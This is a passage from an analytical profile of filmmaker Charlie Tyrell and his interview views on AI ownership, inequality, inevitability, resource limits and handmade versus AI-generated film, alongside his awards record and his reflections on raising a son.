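In October the film earned two nominations at the Critics Choice Documentary Awards, for narration and for science or nature documentary (Movie Mom, *Critics Choice Documentary Awards*, 2026). The narration nomination named Roher and Lindy, who wrote and performed the narration, but not Tyrell. On 8 November the film lost both awards, to *The History of Concrete* and *Nuisance Bear* (Critics Choice Association, *You Can See Everything Wins Five Awards Including Best Documentary Feature*).

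Tyrell has also signed with Cinetic Media, a New York company that manages filmmakers and sells films. His next film may be *Show Me the Past is Real*, a visual essay about objects.

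## What Tyrell says about AI

Tyrell worries most about who will own AI and decide how people use it. He explained his views at greatest length in 2026, when he and Tremper talked for more than an hour with Geoff Nielsen, host of Info-Tech Research Group's podcast.

Tyrell told Nielsen that in 2023, when work on the film began, he was trying to be "a little bit dismissive" of the hyperbole around AI. He now thinks that many people, himself included to some degree, were avoiding the subject. Expecting a child made it harder to ignore.

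Three years later, Tyrell was still anxious. He said that his feelings about AI were, oddly, much the same as at the start, but that they now rested on information rather than instinct, and that some of it had confirmed his fears. The two accounts are not quite consistent, since someone who dismissed the alarm in 2023 shouldn't feel the same after three years of finding reasons for it. Most likely he was already worried and preferred not to examine the subject closely.

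Tyrell told Bui, in *Could AI Make This Documentary?*, an article on the website Inverse, "I believe in the technology, but I don't believe in the tech companies," and said he was "fully an apocaloptimist". His hopes are for the technology and most of his fears are about the people who own it, which isn't quite what the film means by the word.

### Wealth, power and extinction

Tyrell argues that companies sell AI as a tool that helps individuals, while the proceeds from its millions or billions of users go to a few corporations. This makes the corporations' owners richer, and at a certain level of wealth they can influence governments. He also thinks such companies can afford to pay fines and carry on as before. Tremper suggested a harsher penalty, at least for social media, in which regulators could make a company's pages load more slowly after each violation.

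Tyrell gave Nielsen no figures, but Tremper described one way this could happen. A business that replaces employees with AI agents stops paying wages it controls and starts paying for a service whose price somebody else sets. By the time the price goes up, the people who could do the work may have left. Tremper said that Uber's programmers had used up the company's 2026 budget for AI coding by the end of April. Competition between AI companies should limit such price rises, but only while customers can switch easily.

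Some people in the film fear something much worse than inequality. In April 2026, the blog Disassociated quoted a line from the trailer about people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. Muldowney and Bender write that the first group of interviewees convinces Roher that humanity is headed for misery, if not extinction.

Tyrell has put little emphasis on the risk of extinction from AI. When Nielsen asked which scenarios still concerned him, he talked about the wealth gap, not extinction. In that interview and those with Bui and POV Magazine, he did not estimate the chance of extinction or discuss alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Ground News' *Director Charlie Tyrell On Promise & Extinction-Level Threats From AI* (2026), a summary of a video interview, mentions extinction in its headline, but the words it quotes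 from Tyrell are about how driven the companies are. He has discussed AI deception, a subject close to alignment, talking with Killer Movie Reviews in March 2026 about whether AI might one day lie to people, if it doesn't already.

Tyrell calls himself an apocaloptimist, so he probably does not dismiss the risk of extinction. But his public tone differs from that of Roher, who told Democracy Now! in October 2026 that he was "really scared" and was struggling to compartmentalise what he had learned.

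The difference in emphasis matters because the two fears need different remedies. A reliable way to control very capable AI would greatly relieve people who fear extinction, but Tyrell would still have his main worry because the same few companies would own the technology. Spreading AI among more owners wouldn't make it safer by itself, and more competitors might cut more corners. Tyrell hasn't said how he would handle that trade-off.

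### Whether AI's course is inevitable

When Nielsen asked his guests which claims about AI they didn't believe, Tyrell picked the idea that its course is inevitable, including the belief that humans will turn into digital beings or machines as naturally as they evolved from apes. He said people can choose whom they give power to, although this takes a lot of organisation. He wants more than a few people to decide what AI is for, even if that begins in only some countries or communities. Different places need different things from AI, and he wants those needs to determine where the resources go.

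Tyrell complained to POV Magazine that an AI companion had appeared in Google Docs without his asking for it, and that people don't get to vote on the features companies add to their social media.

Tyrell cited human cloning, which Tremper had raised earlier in the podcast, as a precedent for restraint. Tremper had argued that countries have enormous incentives to clone soldiers or grow human organs and have had the technology for 30 or 40 years, but that society decided against it.

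People don't always build whatever they can, and cloning is a fair example. In 1996, scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Thirty years later, nobody has presented credible evidence of a cloned person, and many countries ban attempts to make one.

But human cloning was fairly easy to give up. A cloned soldier would take about 18 years to grow up and would probably fight no better than anyone else. Few businesses stood to profit and almost nobody relied on the technology, so few people had much to lose from a ban. AI companies already have a huge number of customers, large investments to recover, and rivals who would gain if they stopped.

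Governments responded to cloning mostly by prohibiting it, but Tyrell isn't asking for a ban on AI. He wants people to share control of it while they continue to use it. Roher seems to agree that a complete halt is unrealistic. Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI* reports that it is probably too late to stop AI entirely, but that Roher thinks people can try to limit the tech industry's worst impulses.

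Tremper offered two closer comparisons. One was leaded gasoline, a profitable everyday product that governments did remove. He expects getting AI right to be much easier, which seems far too hopeful. Refiners had substitutes for lead, yet the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars stopped only in 2021, about a century after it first went on sale. The other was a campaign involving Deborah Raji, a researcher who appears in the film. It shamed Amazon over how badly its facial recognition software identified people of colour, and Amazon stopped licensing the software to police. This is the best of the precedents, since it concerns AI itself and the campaigners won a limit on one use. But Tremper complained that Amazon also owns Ring, the home camera company, and can license that technology.

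StationLM's *Facing the Future Without Looking Away* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with Tyrell, includes the point that people need to steer a technology early because correcting its course later is much harder, as it was with fossil fuels and social media. By that standard, the public is already late in steering AI. Tyrell is right that AI's future isn't settled, but he is much less convincing about how to change it. He names no institution that could let ordinary people decide what AI companies build, and "more democratic" is mostly a wish without one.

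### Whether progress will run out of resources

Tyrell also expects AI's progress to taper off. He told Nielsen that the planet has finite resources and that AI will run into those limits at some point. Even so, he agrees with Tremper that people should plan as if AI will be able to do everything its makers say it can.

This claim is hard to dispute over the very long run, because no industry can use more electricity and more chips every year forever. But it is little help in predicting the next five or ten years, because Tyrell gives no date and AI could transform most jobs long before it reaches a physical limit. AI systems could also keep improving after the supply of electricity stops growing, for example if engineers doubled the work each watt could do.

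In late 2026, there was little sign that AI was near a limit. The leading models were still improving quickly on broad tests of ability. Bui wrote in the spring that spending on AI had grown from hundreds of billions of dollars to trillions in about three years. That growth doesn't rule out a nearby limit, since companies approaching one would also have to spend more for each improvement, but it does show that they could still afford to continue.

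For three years, Tremper has heard people say that AI would never get hands right, produce sound or show text. It has since done all three, and he calls this kind of reassurance a deadly mistake for artists.

Tyrell points out that, for now, money buys resources such as electricity and chips, so the wealthiest companies get ahead. A shortage could make his main worry worse, because it would probably give those companies an even bigger advantage.

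### Generated images and handmade films

Tyrell speaks with more authority about art. The handmade animation in *The AI Doc* was an aesthetic choice, but he also objects more broadly to using generative AI to make films.

Tyrell told Nielsen that he finds some AI-generated work "a little low class", though he admitted this sounded snobby. His example was a video of two famous characters from different franchises fighting, which he thinks illustrates an idea without telling much of a story. He could turn a picture of an actor into a 3D model and type instructions for it, but he would rather give a real actor the material and see what happens. He sees making a film as that collaboration, which produces the finished film. Apologizing for swearing, he asked "what's the fucking point?" because generating the images skips to the result.

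Tyrell also said that even colleagues who love new technology have become critical of AI's energy use and of how companies train it. Part of that training depends on people, many of them in the Global South, who rate a system's answers so that it learns which to prefer. Tyrell called some of this dystopian.

Tyrell doesn't object to software that assists filmmakers, such as the program that filled out the crowds of orcs in *The Lord of the Rings*. He told POV Magazine that an AI version of Andy Warhol's voice suited *The Andy Warhol Diaries* because Warhol had always tried new devices and the series carried a disclaimer.

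Tyrell thinks audiences will decide what survives. If viewers want stories that AI can produce faster and more cheaply, someone will make them, and the result may take over or remain a niche. He told Nielsen that most people buy quick, cheap furniture and food because they can't afford bespoke work. If audiences treat films the same way, handmade film will become something like a luxury for "hoity toity people", which Tyrell doesn't want because cinema has been accessible entertainment for a century.

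The comparison with furniture is imperfect because a handmade table costs the buyer more, while a cinema ticket usually costs the same whether the film took three months or three years. The greater danger to handmade film is that investors will stop paying for it. Roher expects fewer films and fewer jobs for writers, directors and cinematographers.

The best reply to Tyrell is that AI tools let people without money make films that only studios could make before. The actor Tye Sheridan co-founded Wonder Dynamics, whose software turns ordinary video into 3D animation. MIT Sloan Management Review puts its cost at a fraction of what Hollywood studios typically pay for motion capture, which records an actor's movements for animators. No Film School's *The Filmmakers at Wonder Dynamics Building AI for Filmmakers* describes how it transfers a live performance to a computer-generated character and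 discusses cheaper science-fiction films. A director who uses it can still find an actor and see what they do, which is the part of filmmaking Tyrell says he values.

The founders' argument is strong, though they have a product to sell and low prices may not last. Tyrell's own career supports their argument. Several funders rejected *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes*, and even *The AI Doc*, with a studio and Oscar winners behind it, more or less ran out of money for animation. Paper and ink are cheap, but months of animators' time are expensive, and somebody with a full-time job and no grant may have to choose between using an AI tool and making no film. Tyrell has explained very well why he wouldn't want to work that way, but he hasn't shown that others shouldn't.

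A better objection concerns the people whose work companies use to train the models. Tremper argues that a musician who samples a record makes a choice, while an image generator recombines material from its entire training data, much of which he regards as stolen. He wants artists to be able to consent and get paid. He thinks an ethical model is possible but doesn't believe one exists yet. With such a model, a filmmaker with no budget could use AI without taking anything from other artists.

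### When to use AI at work

Before using AI in his own work, for example to polish an email, Tyrell asks whether he can do the task himself, and if he can, he tries. He makes exceptions when time is short. He was reluctant to recommend any particular tool to Nielsen's listeners. The only one he named was ChatGPT, which was good for a while at finding discount codes for online shops, though that no longer seems to work.

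The reason for the rule is that people who hand over too much of their thinking won't get better at their craft or at communicating. This makes more sense for skills a person wants to keep than for chores like transcribing interviews, which Tyrell's own team left to software.

He also wants to resist the pressure to work faster. He told POV Magazine that technology in general shortens deadlines and the time people spend enjoying and discussing a work before they move on. He would rather go at his own pace, though he conceded to Nielsen that someone who does so "may end up poor". People with less secure jobs may not be able to take that risk.

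### Public involvement and raising a son

When Nielsen asked what gave him hope, Tyrell said that he was cynical by nature, but that ordinary people had started to think about AI and get involved, whereas in 2023 it had seemed unstoppable. He mentioned groups such as the Creators Coalition on AI, with which Tremper works. He believes most people want a happy, peaceful life and will resist when something threatens it. RadioWest's *Worried About AI?* (2026), the programme note for an October interview with both directors, gives their conclusion that the future is up to everyone.

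Tyrell says most of this activity is still discussion. Tremper gives a more concrete example. After Anthropic, an AI company, refused demands from the US Department of War, its rival OpenAI took over the contracts. Tremper says that a million and a half people then cancelled paid ChatGPT subscriptions, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had to reverse course, "at least verbally".

For people who want to learn more, Tyrell recommends Karen Hao, a journalist who appears in the film and wrote *Empire of AI*. He found some interviewees so rooted in the tech world that they perhaps didn't know life outside it. He considered Hao among the best informed and also "more well-rounded as a human being". He likes that her book leaves room for outcomes that benefit people. Tremper also recommends Hao.

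Fatherhood gave Tyrell a way into the subject. On the podcast that StationLM summarised, he said he can't contribute to a documentary unless something in his own experience suits it. But when Wang asked if he would also appear on camera as an expectant father, Tyrell gave "the coldest no". He had already made one autobiographical film, and he thought two fathers with two babies would confuse the audience.

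Nielsen asked Tyrell whether having a son and knowing more about AI had made him less alarmed. Tyrell said it hadn't, though he was now better informed. He had expected to help his son through experiences he remembered from his own boyhood, such as by reassuring him that failing a fifth-grade math test doesn't matter in the long run, but he can't do that for a world he has never lived in. Screen Daily notes that in the film, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, gives Roher a bleak answer about having a child now.

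Tyrell acknowledges that every generation faces some technological change. His grandparents' generation talked about people who had grown up without plumbing or electricity. But those changes took many decades, while much of the change he sees now has happened within his toddler's lifetime. Tyrell says it "sucks" that his son will have to deal with some of it alone. He plans to stay informed and let his son teach him things, and he expects to feel old and in the way by the time the boy is about ten.

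Tyrell told POV Magazine that he wants his son to know the Canadian outdoors, as he did growing up. There is so much to take in there, he said, that nobody wants to look at a phone. He calls this "slow time" and admits that it's a corny Canadian dad answer.
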